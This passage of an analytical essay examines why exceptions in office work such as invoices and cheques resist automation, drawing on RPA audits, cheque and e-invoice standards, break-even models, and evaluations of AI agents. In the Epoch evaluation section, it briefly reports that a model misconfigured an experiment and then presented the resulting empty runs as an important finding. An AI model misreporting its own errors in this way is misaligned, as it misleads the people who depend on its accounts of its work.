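Much office work involves copying information between programs that weren't built to work together. Robotic process automation (RPA) software does this through the screen, as a clerk would, so the company can keep both programs as they are. A "bot" might open an email, copy an invoice number, paste it into a form in the accounting system and click "save".

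A bot follows fixed steps, so a change that a clerk would hardly notice can stop it. If a software update moves a button or renames a field, the bot may click on nothing or type into the wrong box. Even when the screen stays the same, the bot has no step for a case nobody planned for, such as a contract with two purchasers.

Wornow, McIntyre and colleagues (2024) heard about both problems in interviews for *Automating the Enterprise with Foundation Models*. A hospital spent about 18 months on a bot for dealing with insurers. It handled two narrow tasks for one department and one insurer, and saved about a fifth of one person's time. Quarterly updates to the hospital's records system and constant changes to insurers' websites kept breaking it. The hospital eventually built a direct data connection for the bot so that it depended less on what was on the screen.

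The other organisation, a large company that sells to businesses, used a bot to process invoices. The bot took a year to deploy and was right only 60% of the time at first. After six more months it reached 95%. Five people working with the bot could then do work that had taken 20, but two full-time staff had to monitor it, because a single wrong invoice could cost tens of thousands of dollars. The company decided against using RPA for anything else.

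Doing the work with a quarter of the staff is a success by most standards. Wornow and colleagues chose these two cases to show the limits of RPA while proposing an alternative based on AI models, so the cases probably don't represent RPA as a whole. Their alternative completed 40% of its 30 test tasks.

Auditors with no commercial interest in automation have checked the results at two US government agencies. *HUD's Robotic Process Automation Program Was Not Efficient or Effective* (2023), by the inspector general of the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), examined a claim that 14 bots were saving 13,644 hours of work a year. Staff were using only seven bots, which saved about 1,015 hours, or 7% of the claim. Of the other seven, offices had abandoned two without ever using them, three were finished but not in use, and the department had counted two twice.

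The department had chosen poor projects and hadn't checked what became of them, and this mattered more than changes to forms. It spent at least $489,885 on a bot to remind employees about overdue security training, a job that its ordinary email and spreadsheet programs could probably have done. The bot was expected to save 100 hours a year, so even after five years of use each hour saved would have cost almost $1,000. Another bot took three years to build, and by then staff had processed the transactions by hand.

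HUD OIG mentioned a more successful programme at the General Services Administration (GSA), which reported saving 430,000 hours in total, but HUD OIG hadn't verified the figure. Later in 2023, GSA's own inspector general, GSA OIG, found that the agency lacked evidence for its claimed savings. The bots may still have saved time, since the finding concerns the agency's records. In its June 2026 *Implementation Review of Corrective Action Plan*, GSA OIG accepted that the agency had dealt with the auditors' recommendations.

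A fixed script can still beat an AI agent when the screen doesn't change. Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues (2026, *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance*) built a script and an agent to download breast-scan reports for 69 patients from a laboratory's website, and ran both twice, a week apart.

| | Script | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions about which documents to collect | 98.9% | 96.5% |
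| Time per patient | 16 seconds | 207 seconds |
| Cost per report | $0.03 | $0.19 |

The agent used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model that was far from the best available by late 2026. A better model might have closed the accuracy gap, but it would have had more trouble matching the script's speed and cost. The test also used a stable website, so it did not cover websites that change, where agents should have the advantage.

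The developers had also solved the hardest part of the task beforehand. Document titles on the website were inconsistent, and some letters about surgery had names similar to those of the scan reports. While exploring the site, the developers found a side panel that displayed each document's text, and they built both systems to use it. Somebody would have to explore the site again if the laboratory redesigned it. That fits a finding cited in *Robotic Process Automation* (2020), a review of earlier research, that RPA is cheap to introduce but can be costly and tedious to maintain.

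### Making every cheque alike

Cabot's cameras and character-recognition software handled whatever customers had written. The sorting machines instead relied on every cheque carrying the same kind of code in the same place. This illustrates Herbert Simon's remark that controlling the environment can substitute for flexibility.

The American Bankers Association introduced magnetic-ink codes in 1956, but some cheques still lacked them a decade later. According to the St. Louis Fed (1967), the Federal Reserve, which passes cheques between banks, decided that after 1 September 1967 it would no longer treat a cheque without its bank's code as a cheque. The bank that sent it in would wait longer for its money and might have to pay a charge.

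The machines could process 60,000 coded cheques an hour, while other cheques went through slower equipment at about 1,500 an hour or had to be sorted by hand. In April 1967 about 2% of cheques nationwide lacked the code. In a batch of a million, the uncoded cheques would take 13 hours on the slow equipment, while the other 98% would take 16 hours on the fast machine. In the St. Louis district, where 6.4% lacked the code, the uncoded cheques would take almost 43 hours and the rest less than 16. Eliminating the last few uncoded cheques was therefore worth considerable effort, and the bank put up notices in shops and attached warning labels to cheques.

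The codes also created a new kind of error. Customers without their own chequebook sometimes took another bank's cheque, crossed out its name and wrote in their own bank's. A clerk would understand the change immediately, but the machine followed the magnetic code, which still identified the original bank, and sent the cheque there. The St. Louis Fed called these cheques the biggest problem for the computer.

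The next obstacle was having to deliver paper cheques. By 2003 banks could photograph cheques, but a bank collecting payment still had to deliver the original unless the other bank had agreed to accept something else. To stop moving paper, it would have needed agreements with nearly every bank in the country. The Check Clearing for the 21st Century Act, passed that year, let a bank send an image and have a paper copy printed for any bank that insisted on paper. The copy had the same legal standing as the original.

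When the law took effect in October 2004, every cheque the Federal Reserve processed was on paper. The Federal Reserve (2010) reported that by early 2010 almost 99% were images and that it had reduced its paper-processing sites from 45 to one. The obstacle had been a legal requirement to deliver paper, which better handwriting recognition could not have removed.

The savings took time to arrive. GAO's *Check 21 Act* (2008), a report by the auditors who work for Congress, found no overall fall in the Federal Reserve's cheque-processing costs by the end of 2007, probably because the Fed was paying for paper and electronic systems at once. Its staff did spend fewer hours on cheques, 1.3 million in the last quarter of 2007, down from 2.1 million six years earlier, partly because people were writing fewer cheques. Several of the largest banks also blamed the cost of running two systems for the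 delay, while three smaller banks that had mostly moved to images said they were spending less on labour and transport.

Making cheques uniform did little to reduce the exceptions work upstairs at Cabot. The bank still needed 650 people for it more than 30 years after American banks began using magnetic codes. The code identifies the account but can't show whether the bank should let a good customer overdraw it.

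### Invoices that nobody has to read

A structured electronic invoice applies the same idea to accounts payable. The supplier sends a file in which each item has a label that software recognises, such as the invoice date, the supplier's tax number or the quantity on the third line. An emailed PDF doesn't count, because the buyer's software would still have to work out what each number means.

| Problem | What happens with a structured invoice |
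|---|---|
| Blurred text or an ambiguous date | It disappears |
| Two spellings of one supplier's name | It mostly disappears, because the tax number identifies the supplier |
| A missing compulsory field, or lines that don't add up | Software can return the invoice to the supplier before a clerk sees it |
| No purchase order number | It remains unless the buyer insists on a number |
| Which account or building bears the cost | It remains unless the buyer gives the supplier a code to include |
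| No record that the goods arrived | It remains |
| A dispute over quantity or price | It remains, though software finds the mismatch sooner |
| A charge that the customer has already paid | It remains, because the file can be correct in form and wrong in substance |

The European standard for electronic invoices has a space for the buyer's own codes, but the supplier can fill it in only if the buyer has already worked out the code, perhaps when placing the order. A fixed format therefore moves the coding earlier, and helps little when somebody phones a contractor without raising an order. Three-way matching still needs a warehouse worker to record what arrived.

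Governments have usually made electronic invoices compulsory to collect more value added tax (VAT), rather than to save clerks' time. Peru brought businesses into its system in stages, so economists could compare those that had joined with those that hadn't. Bellon, Dabla-Norris and colleagues (2022), in *Digitalization to improve tax compliance*, found that firms reported over 5% more sales, purchases and value added in the first year after they began using electronic invoices, with the effect concentrated among smaller firms. This shows that a government can get businesses to change how they send invoices and has reason to do so, but the study doesn't measure how much work the change saved accounts departments.

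Italy has required most domestic invoices to pass through a state exchange since January 2019. The exchange checks each file and rejects any that break the rules, so the supplier has to correct the fault before the invoice counts as issued. With paper invoices, the buyer's clerk would have found many of these faults.

The European Union is now extending the approach across borders. EU governments adopted a package called VAT in the Digital Age in March 2025, and its rules on invoices take effect in stages:

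- Since April 2025, a member state has been able to require electronic invoices for domestic sales without first getting special permission from the EU.
- From 1 July 2030, businesses must use structured invoices for sales to businesses in other member states, and report the data to the tax authorities.
- By 1 January 2035, countries that already had their own reporting systems, such as Italy, must bring them into line with the EU's.

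The change needs no new invention. It takes ten years mostly because it is hard to get millions of businesses and 27 governments to use compatible systems.

### Who can impose a format

A company can buy software designed to process varied invoices and start using it without its suppliers' agreement. But it then has to deal with whatever they send, and every new layout is another chance for an error. Uniform invoices are much easier to process, but somebody has to make suppliers adopt a standard format.

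That takes the power to refuse anything else, or at least to make it slow and expensive. The Federal Reserve had that power because it processed so many cheques. A tax authority has it because businesses need valid invoices to reclaim VAT. A very large buyer can use it too, by telling suppliers it won't pay an invoice without an order number. A small firm can't do the same to its electricity company, so it will probably have to read whatever bill arrives until a government intervenes.

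The power to refuse an old format isn't always enough to replace it, because existing rules may protect it. Cheque images spread only after Congress required banks to accept a printed copy of the image in place of the original cheque. The law didn't require any bank to switch to images. Each bank could switch when it suited, because those still using paper could process the printed copies.

Requiring uniform inputs also shifts work onto whoever supplies them. A supplier that sends three invoices a month may have to buy software so that its customers can employ fewer clerks. Restaurant apps and kiosks similarly have customers pick "no pickles" from a list, so the software doesn't have to interpret speech. This works as long as what people want is on the list. The bank customer who crossed out one bank's name and wrote in another made a clear request, but the format had no place for it.

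## What it costs to automate the last exceptions

A company can prevent some exceptions by making its inputs uniform, as banks did with cheques. For the rest, it can pay someone to handle each case or pay for a fix that handles them automatically. Often the fix is possible but costs more than it saves.

### When a fix pays for itself

Suppose a type of exception comes up f times a year, handling one by hand costs h, and a fix would last L years. If building and maintaining the fix costs F in total, it saves money when

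f × h × L > F

The housing department's training-reminder bot failed this test badly. A rare exception can fail it even if a programmer could write the fix in a few days, so the fact that people still handle an exception by hand doesn't by itself show that a machine couldn't.

A hypothetical company has 20,000 exceptions a year, of 1,000 types. The second most common type comes up half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. The most common type occurs about 2,672 times a year and the rarest fewer than three times. Handling an exception costs $8, and a fix costs $4,000 and lasts three years.

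A fix pays for itself if its type of exception occurs at least 167 times a year. Only the 16 most common types do, and they account for about 45% of exceptions. Fixing them costs $64,000 and saves about $217,000 over three years. Fixing the 17th type would save $3,772, slightly less than it would cost, and fixing the rarest would save $64. Fixing all 1,000 types would cost $4 million and save $480,000.

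If a fix costs $400, 160 types are worth fixing and the share rises to about 76%. The company still spends $64,000, because it buys ten times as many fixes at a tenth of the price. With these frequencies, each tenfold fall in cost adds about 31 percentage points to the share, until a fix costs less than $64 and every type is worth fixing.

| Assumption changed | Types worth fixing | Share of exceptions |
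|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 45% |
| A fix costs $400 | 160 | 76% |
| A fix lasts one year because the rules change | 5 | 31% |
| The company has 2,000 exceptions a year | 1 | 13% |

The savings also depend on how evenly the exceptions are spread across types. If all 1,000 types were equally common, each would occur 20 times a year and each fix would save $480. No fix would recover its cost at $4,000, but every fix would at $400.

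### What general-purpose models change

A general-purpose model can make each fix cheaper, because a clerk may be able to add a sentence to its instructions instead of waiting for a programmer to write and test code. It may also handle types of exception that nobody has listed. In that case the company pays one set-up cost for many types, and the savings from a rare type don't have to cover the cost of a separate fix. If setting up and running the model costs the invented company $150,000 over three years, the model pays for itself once it correctly handles about 31% of exceptions, of any type.

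Other costs fall less, because somebody still has to find out what the rule is and notice when it changes. Rules can also interfere with one another. Olivera warns that each new rule makes an invoice system more fragile, until the system is harder to maintain than the manual work it replaced. Suppose a fix costs $400 plus $5 for every rule already in place, because someone has to test them together. Then only 80 types of exception are worth fixing, instead of 160, and the share of exceptions the fixes cover falls from 76% to 66%.

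### The cost of checking

A model also makes mistakes, and someone may have to look for them. Suppose it handles a share p of cases correctly, checking a case costs v, and the checker spots every error and redoes the case by hand for h. The average cost is v + (1 − p)h, which is less than h only if

v < ph

Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) reach the same condition for a single step in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, although in their model the worker reruns the AI after a failure instead of redoing the work.

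If the model is 95% accurate and handling a case by hand costs $8, checking each case and redoing the errors by hand saves money only if a check costs less than $7.60. A $3 check brings the average cost down to $3.40 per case. But if the checker has to reopen the order, the receipt and the contract, the check may cost as much as doing the work. The average is then $8.40, which is more than the company would spend without the model.

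Higher accuracy saves little if someone still checks everything. Going from 95% to 99% reduces the average cost from $3.40 to $3.08, because the $3 check remains. At 99%, the company spends $300 on checking for each error it finds.

The company could instead leave some cases unchecked. If an undetected error costs D, and a case has a probability e of being wrong, checking it is worthwhile when

e(D − h) > v

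If a check costs $3 and each undetected error costs $100, the company should check any case with more than about a 3.3% chance of being wrong. It can check only those cases if the system identifies them.

Two systems might each get 50 of 1,000 cases wrong. The first doesn't indicate which ones, so every case has a 5% chance of being wrong and the company checks them all. The second marks 100 cases as doubtful, and these include 45 of the 50 errors.

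| | Same confidence in every case | Marks doubtful cases |
|---|---|---|
| Checking | $3,000 | $300 |
| Redoing the errors found | $400 | $360 |
| Undetected errors | $0 | $500 |
| Total | $3,400 | $1,160 |

Handling all 1,000 cases by hand would cost $8,000. The second system costs about a third as much as the first, with the same accuracy. The first becomes cheaper only if an undetected error costs more than $548. The company also has to know that the second system reliably marks the cases it is likely to get wrong, so it should check a random sample of the unmarked cases too.

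*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) describes research by Agarwal and co-authors that supports this division of labour. Agarwal's team found that the best policy is to automate the cases where the machine's prediction is confident and send the uncertain ones to people. Once a company does this, showing people the machine's predictions adds little. People give the predictions too little weight, and make less effort when a prediction looks confident.

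### Which vision tasks were worth automating

*Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) applied a similar break-even test to real jobs. It covered computer vision, software that interprets images, because the costs were better understood than those of language models.

They searched a US government database of job tasks and found 414 that computer vision might do, such as checking that a tray contains the required items. They surveyed people who knew the tasks about how accurate a worker had to be, and estimated what a system with that accuracy would cost to build and run for five years. They compared that cost with what firms of different sizes paid people for the same work.

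One of the study's examples is a bakery with five bakers, who each earn $48,000 a year and spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients. Automating the checks would save about $14,000 a year. The standard system in the study cost $1.765 million to build and $242,840 a year to maintain, or almost $3 million over five years, not counting data and computing.

Svanberg and colleagues found that firms would profit from automating vision tasks that account for only 23% of the pay for such work. Even with free data, free computing and a small engineering team, the share rose only to 49%. It reached 88% if a single system could do each task for the whole economy. Costs had to fall exponentially for the share worth automating to rise steadily, as in the invented example.

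*The last mile problem in AI*, a Brookings article by members of the same team, uses "last mile" for the cost of adapting a general system to each business. The study's estimate of that cost is a weak point because the engineering figures came from one project, which predicted time series rather than interpreting images. About 40% of the tasks also needed accuracy above 95%, which was outside the range of the data used to estimate costs.

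The result is now mainly of historical interest, because it depends on firms having to train a system for each task. Svanberg and colleagues doubted that general models would remove this need, partly because companies keep many of the relevant images private. If a general model can do a task from written instructions, much of the cost they counted disappears.

In March 2026, Li and colleagues, including several of the original researchers, updated the study to allow for partial automation, in which AI does some of a task and people do the rest. They ran new experiments to measure the resources that accuracy requires. For a simple yes-or-no task, a small system replaced 80% of the human time. Raising that to 91% took four times the data, five times the training steps and a model 20 times as large.

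| Who shares each system | Share of vision-task pay worth automating |
|---|---|
| One firm | 10.8% |
| An industry group | 96.7% |
| The whole US economy | 99.6% |

The 10.8% consists of 8.4% from partial automation and 2.4% from full automation. It is lower than the earlier 23%, but the two figures don't show a trend, because the update used new cost estimates and counted only the visual part of each task. The update also relied on a survey from late 2023 and on vision models far smaller than today's general-purpose models.

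Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation will often be the long-run outcome, rather than a step toward full automation. Their figures support this only if each firm builds its own system. When one system serves the whole economy, full automation alone covers 95.8% of the pay for vision tasks. Companies that sell general-purpose models already spread their development costs over many customers. But each customer still has to supply its own rules, such as which account pays for tableware, and it can't share the cost of doing so with firms whose rules differ.

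### When one step depends on the next

Both vision studies judge each task separately. Demirer and colleagues instead model work as a fixed sequence of steps, all of which somebody or something must complete. A worker can do a step by hand or give it to AI and check the result. If AI does several steps in a row, the worker checks only the last one. If that check fails, the AI repeats the whole chain. With a checking time of t for the last step, the expected human time is

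t / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

where each q is the AI's chance of getting that step right. This is the product rule again, but each added step now also saves a check.

As a result, it can make sense to give AI a step that a person does better. One of their examples has three steps:

| Step | Time by hand | Time to check AI | AI's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
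| Third | 8 | 4 | 90% |

If each step is considered separately, only the third is worth giving to AI, and the total time is 35.4. But if AI does all three, the expected time is 4 / (0.95 × 0.30 × 0.90), or 15.6. Although the chain succeeds only about one time in four, the worker never has to do or check the slow first step.

The order of the steps matters too. In another example, two steps suit AI fairly well and two suit it badly. If they alternate, the fastest plan uses no AI and takes 28 units of time. If the two suitable steps are next to each other, AI does both and the total falls to about 24. A company may therefore leave a step to people, even though AI could do it, when the steps before and after it are manual.

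Gains can also come in jumps. A better model may make little difference until it can reliably complete a longer series of steps, and then the company hands over several steps at once.

Demirer and colleagues found patterns consistent with this in data on how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. AI tended to do neighbouring steps, and people used it less in workflows where the steps suited to AI were scattered. The evidence is indirect. AI may do neighbouring steps simply because they resemble each other, and in one of the two datasets a language model supplied the order of the steps.

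The model also assumes that the final check catches every error and that each attempt succeeds or fails independently of earlier ones. Neither assumption holds for much accounting work. A wrong entry can pass the usual checks, and an AI system that has no information about a company's rule may make the same mistake on every attempt.

### What happens to a job that is 90% automated

Suppose a job has ten steps that each take ten minutes by hand. AI does nine of them with 98% reliability, checking its work takes four minutes, and a person has to do the remaining step. Under Demirer and colleagues' formula, the job takes about 15 minutes if the human step comes first or last. If it comes fifth, the job takes about 19 minutes, because the worker has to check the AI's work twice, once before the human step and once after. Automating 90% of the steps therefore saves 81–85% of the time.

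On its own, the remaining human step would be worth giving to AI only at a success rate above 40%. As the fifth step, it is worth handing over at about 26%, because doing so joins the two chains and saves a check. The model therefore predicts that companies may automate the last human step while AI is still bad at it.

In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) make different assumptions and reach a more hopeful conclusion for the worker. The O-ring was the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, and economists use the name for work in which one bad part can ruin the whole. In this model, output is the quality of every task multiplied together. A worker has a fixed amount of time, and machines do their tasks at a fixed quality. When machines take over some tasks, the worker can spend more time on the others and do them better.

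The aleximas newsletter, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, works through a version in which quality rises in proportion to time. If machines take over nine of ten equal tasks, the worker has ten times as long for the last one. Output changes by a factor of

10 × (machine quality / worker's earlier quality)⁹

Output rises tenfold if the machines match the worker's earlier quality, and it still rises if they are only 78% as good. This makes the worker more valuable, so wages can go up.

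This may suit a lawyer who can spend the extra time on strategy. It suits invoice exceptions less well, because a clerk who spends ten times as long on a missing receipt won't resolve it ten times as well. The clerk is more likely to use the time to handle more exceptions. But a company doesn't receive many more invoices just because they are cheaper to process, so it would probably need fewer clerks.

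Gans makes a similar distinction in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, responding to a suggestion by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that if AI automates 90% of a job, people will all do the other 10%. Gans argues that the outcome depends partly on demand and on how much expertise the remaining work needs. If software takes over an accounting clerk's routine bookkeeping and leaves the exceptions, wages may rise while the number of clerks falls. Something like this happened to the exceptions clerks at Cabot Bank, though mostly because the bank reorganised their work.

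Skill at handling exceptions may also depend on doing routine work. A clerk who never sees an ordinary invoice may find it harder to recognise a strange one. In Trammell's *Workflows and Automation*, doing one task makes a worker better at related ones, so workers keep doing some tasks that a machine could do. Automating the first few tasks in a related group therefore adds little output, and automating the rest adds more.

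The aleximas newsletter points out that firms may have the strongest incentive to automate the last task in a job, because only then can they stop paying the worker. After the invented company fixes 160 types of exception, the other 840 produce about 4,900 exceptions a year. At $8 each, these cost about $117,000 over three years. If the company has to employ a clerk at $60,000 a year to handle them, the cost rises to $180,000. Fixing all 840 types at $400 each would cost $336,000, so the company would still keep the clerk.

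Fixing those 840 types at $200 each costs $168,000, and the company saves money by fixing them all at once. If it could pay $8 for each exception instead of employing someone, it would stop after fixing 320 types in total. The last exceptions could therefore stay manual for years and then be automated together.

In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) expect the economy as a whole to automate its last tasks slowly. In their model, automation spreads as data accumulates, and people's share of tasks eventually shrinks as a power of time. For example, if the share halved whenever the time since automation began doubled, reaching 1% would take ten times as long as reaching 10%. Individual departments could still lose their last manual work suddenly, as long as they did so at different times.

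## Will more capable models close the gap?

Fixes for exceptions are getting cheaper partly because AI models are improving, so the remaining manual work might disappear within a few more releases. Some researchers expect roughly that. Others think models can't replace employees until they learn on the job, or that models' reliability is improving much more slowly than their capabilities. Still others think companies change too slowly for better models to matter much in the short run. More than one of these views could be right, but they lead to different expectations for an accounts department in 2028.

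### Longer and longer software tasks

The best-known evidence of rapid progress comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It measures how hard a task is by how long a skilled person takes to do it. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that METR estimates the model has a 50% chance of completing. A model that succeeds usually finishes several times faster than a skilled person would.

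METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a method in which people and models attempt the same tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A program can check the results. METR then fits a curve showing how each model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer.

The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Between 2019 and 2025 it had doubled about every seven months, according to METR (2026). In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that it was doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. If the faster pace lasts another two years, the horizon will pass 2,700 hours, well over a year of full-time work.

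Even people who work on these measurements have struggled to predict them. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, Claude Opus 4.6 was already at about 12 hours, and Cotra called her forecasts much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). November's figure of 27 hours was close to her original guess, although METR had changed the tasks by then.

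The pace of growth is more certain than the length of the horizons. As of January 2026, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if the people METR timed were systematically faster or slower than typical, the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere between 12 and 62 hours.

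METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, though from different starting points. Scores have also risen quickly on the tests of office work described earlier. The top score on *CoworkerBench*'s simulated workdays more than tripled in seven months, and the top score on *τ-Knowledge*'s banking tasks doubled in nine. Anyone who says that models can't do a particular office task therefore has to explain why next year's models won't be able to either.

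### Why a 27-hour horizon leaves five-minute jobs undone

Most routine tasks are short. The lawyers in *Better Bill GPT* took three to five minutes to review an invoice, and a drive-through visit takes about five minutes. Processing a year's invoices still counts as a short task in METR's sense, because METR treats a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. If length were the main obstacle, the models of early 2025 could have handled most invoices.

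The monthly close is an exception because each month's work depends on the previous month's. It resembles METR's typical long task, in which someone fixing a complicated system finds another problem after each fix.

For short tasks, the success rate matters more than the horizon. A company can't use software that is right half the time to pay its suppliers. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that METR measured GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success, but only 25 minutes for 80%. METR doesn't report a horizon at 99% because measuring one would take many more very short tasks.

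It is possible to make a rough estimate. A logistic curve fitted to the logarithm of task length has the form

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where P is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5's two horizons imply that b is about 0.81, which puts its 99% horizon at about 29 seconds. A model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours and an equally steep curve would have an 80% horizon of about 4.9 hours and a 99% horizon of about six minutes.

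The six-minute figure is extrapolated far beyond the data, from a 2025 model's curve to newer models and different tasks. But it shows how a model could do some jobs that take a person several days and still be barely reliable enough to handle an invoice.

METR's tasks also leave out the background knowledge that clerks rely on. Each task is self-contained, and the people METR times have about as much context as a new employee or a freelancer. METR therefore warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do eight hours of an experienced professional's usual work. Nobody could work out from Riedewald's invoice for tea, cookies and plates which account the plates belong in, however long they spent on it. METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the work as a whole instead of running an automatic check.

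The November update added some tasks of this kind. In one, models had to design new tests of AI for METR's researchers to use. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report, says METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Even so, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

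### Whether reliability lags behind

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that reliability improves more slowly than capability. A model's average score can rise while users still don't know which answers to trust. On 34% of *CoworkerBench* tasks, for example, GPT-6.2 Astra passed some of its three runs and failed others.

Other failures are consistent, which makes them easier for a company to plan around. METR looked at tasks close to GPT-5's 50% horizon and found that the model always succeeded on about a third of them and always failed on another third. If it succeeded half the time on the rest, about two-thirds of its failures were on tasks it never got right.

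Reliability can seem to lag even when a model improves steadily. Under the formula above, the ratio of successes to failures is (h/t)ᵇ, which grows by about 76% each time the horizon doubles. At METR's current pace, a model would take about 14 months to go from 50% to 90% on tasks of a given length, another 15 months to reach 99%, and 15 more to reach 99.9%. Its score would rise by 40 points, then 9, then 0.9, even though the model was improving at a constant rate.

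On one of the tests described earlier, reliability has improved about as much as single-attempt performance. Between March 2026 and Sierra's later update, the best single-attempt score on the *τ-Knowledge* banking tasks rose by about 12 points, and the best score for four successes in a row rose by about 11. But the best model still completes a task four times in a row only a fifth of the time, so it is a long way from being able to run a bank's help desk alone.

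### How agents do on real work

OpenAI has measured how often coding agents complete its own researchers' tasks without help, in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

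Success also depended on the kind of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the increase since March may not be due entirely to better models.

These rates are much lower than METR's horizons would suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates that, at 80% success, horizons inferred from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. Its figures imply that OpenAI's agents reach 80% success only on tasks that take a person about 12 minutes or less.

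Naam's benchmark horizons are probably too long. He reconstructs them from models' scores on a separate index, and one reconstruction gives 26.7 hours at 80% success for September. In November, METR measured a horizon of up to 27 hours at 50% success, so the 80% horizon must be shorter. But even the rough estimate of 4.9 hours above is about 25 times as long as 12 minutes.

Part of the remaining gap comes from how each organisation estimates time. METR times newcomers, who take longer than someone who knows the project, so the same task can count as longer in METR's data. Some of the tasks OpenAI's researchers assign may also be impossible, which would lower the success rate for tasks of every length.

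If Naam's estimate is right, success falls only from 80% to 46% as tasks lengthen from 12 minutes to about three hours. Many of the failures on short tasks must therefore have causes other than length. One may be missing background information, which would affect a five-minute invoice as much as a three-hour task.

Epoch AI, a research group, tests models on its employees' work and grades them by the standard it expects of its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements across five kinds of task. Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for changes.

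In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. In another, Claude Fable 5.1 saw many examples of Epoch's charts and still produced a cluttered one, whereas Epoch's designer made a clean, simple one. The designer followed a house style that the model had to infer from examples, much as an invoice system has to infer a company's coding rules from past entries.

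*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported results for six models. None met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%.

A model with a high average score can still leave a lot of work for people. By the product rule, a model that meets each of ten requirements 82% of the time meets all ten only 14% of the time. At 98% each, it meets all ten 82% of the time. So scores could climb for years with almost no effect on jobs, and then many tasks could become automatable within a short period, which is roughly what Hong and colleagues expect.

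More capable models have already closed the gap on one task. Epoch dropped basic chart-making from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually makes an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. A test that drops tasks once models can do them will always make models look incapable of the job, so the "none of six models" result somewhat understates their progress.

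### Learning on the job

In a 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described spending more than a hundred hours trying to build small AI tools for editing his show. He concluded that large companies were holding back on AI because it is "genuinely hard to get normal humanlike labor out of LLMs", not because their managers were too stodgy. He thought even capable models lacked some basic abilities, above all continual learning, the ability to keep improving through experience.

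A new clerk who miscodes a freight bill gets corrected, remembers the correction and gradually learns how the company works. A language model doesn't normally change between conversations, so someone has to realise there is a correction to record and put it where the model will find it. In December 2025, Patel still thought human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years, according to the Dwarkesh Podcast.

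By November 2026, Patel had changed his mind about how long the wait would be. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He gives two main reasons. The first is that AI went from struggling to add four-digit numbers in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of a few famous math problems with a million-dollar reward, in 2026. The second is that he thinks AI research resembles the parts of mathematics that models are good at, because researchers can usually measure whether a new method works.

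AI is already speeding up this research. Patel cites METR's assessment that Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, and that most of the increase probably came from the company's use of AI. Anthropic reports that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

Patel still thinks today's models have the same weakness. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he says that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but "can't be my video editor". He expects automated research to make as much progress in a single year as was made between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and to produce models as generally capable as people. On this view, AI researchers, many of them AIs, will make it possible to automate invoices by solving the general problem of learning rather than by working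 on invoices specifically.

One listener objected that the hard part of research is turning a vague goal into something measurable. Patel replied that general measures exist, such as how quickly a system masters a video game it has never seen. That seems a reasonable test of learning, but a game gives constant feedback, while an accounts department may get none for months, as happened with the misplaced hosting bills.

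In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil puts the chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029 at about 20%, while Daniel Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

Companies also have partial substitutes for continual learning, such as PredictAP's daily retraining and the short files of conventions that Tian and colleagues gave their agents. Such files help only if people keep them up to date.

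### How quickly companies change

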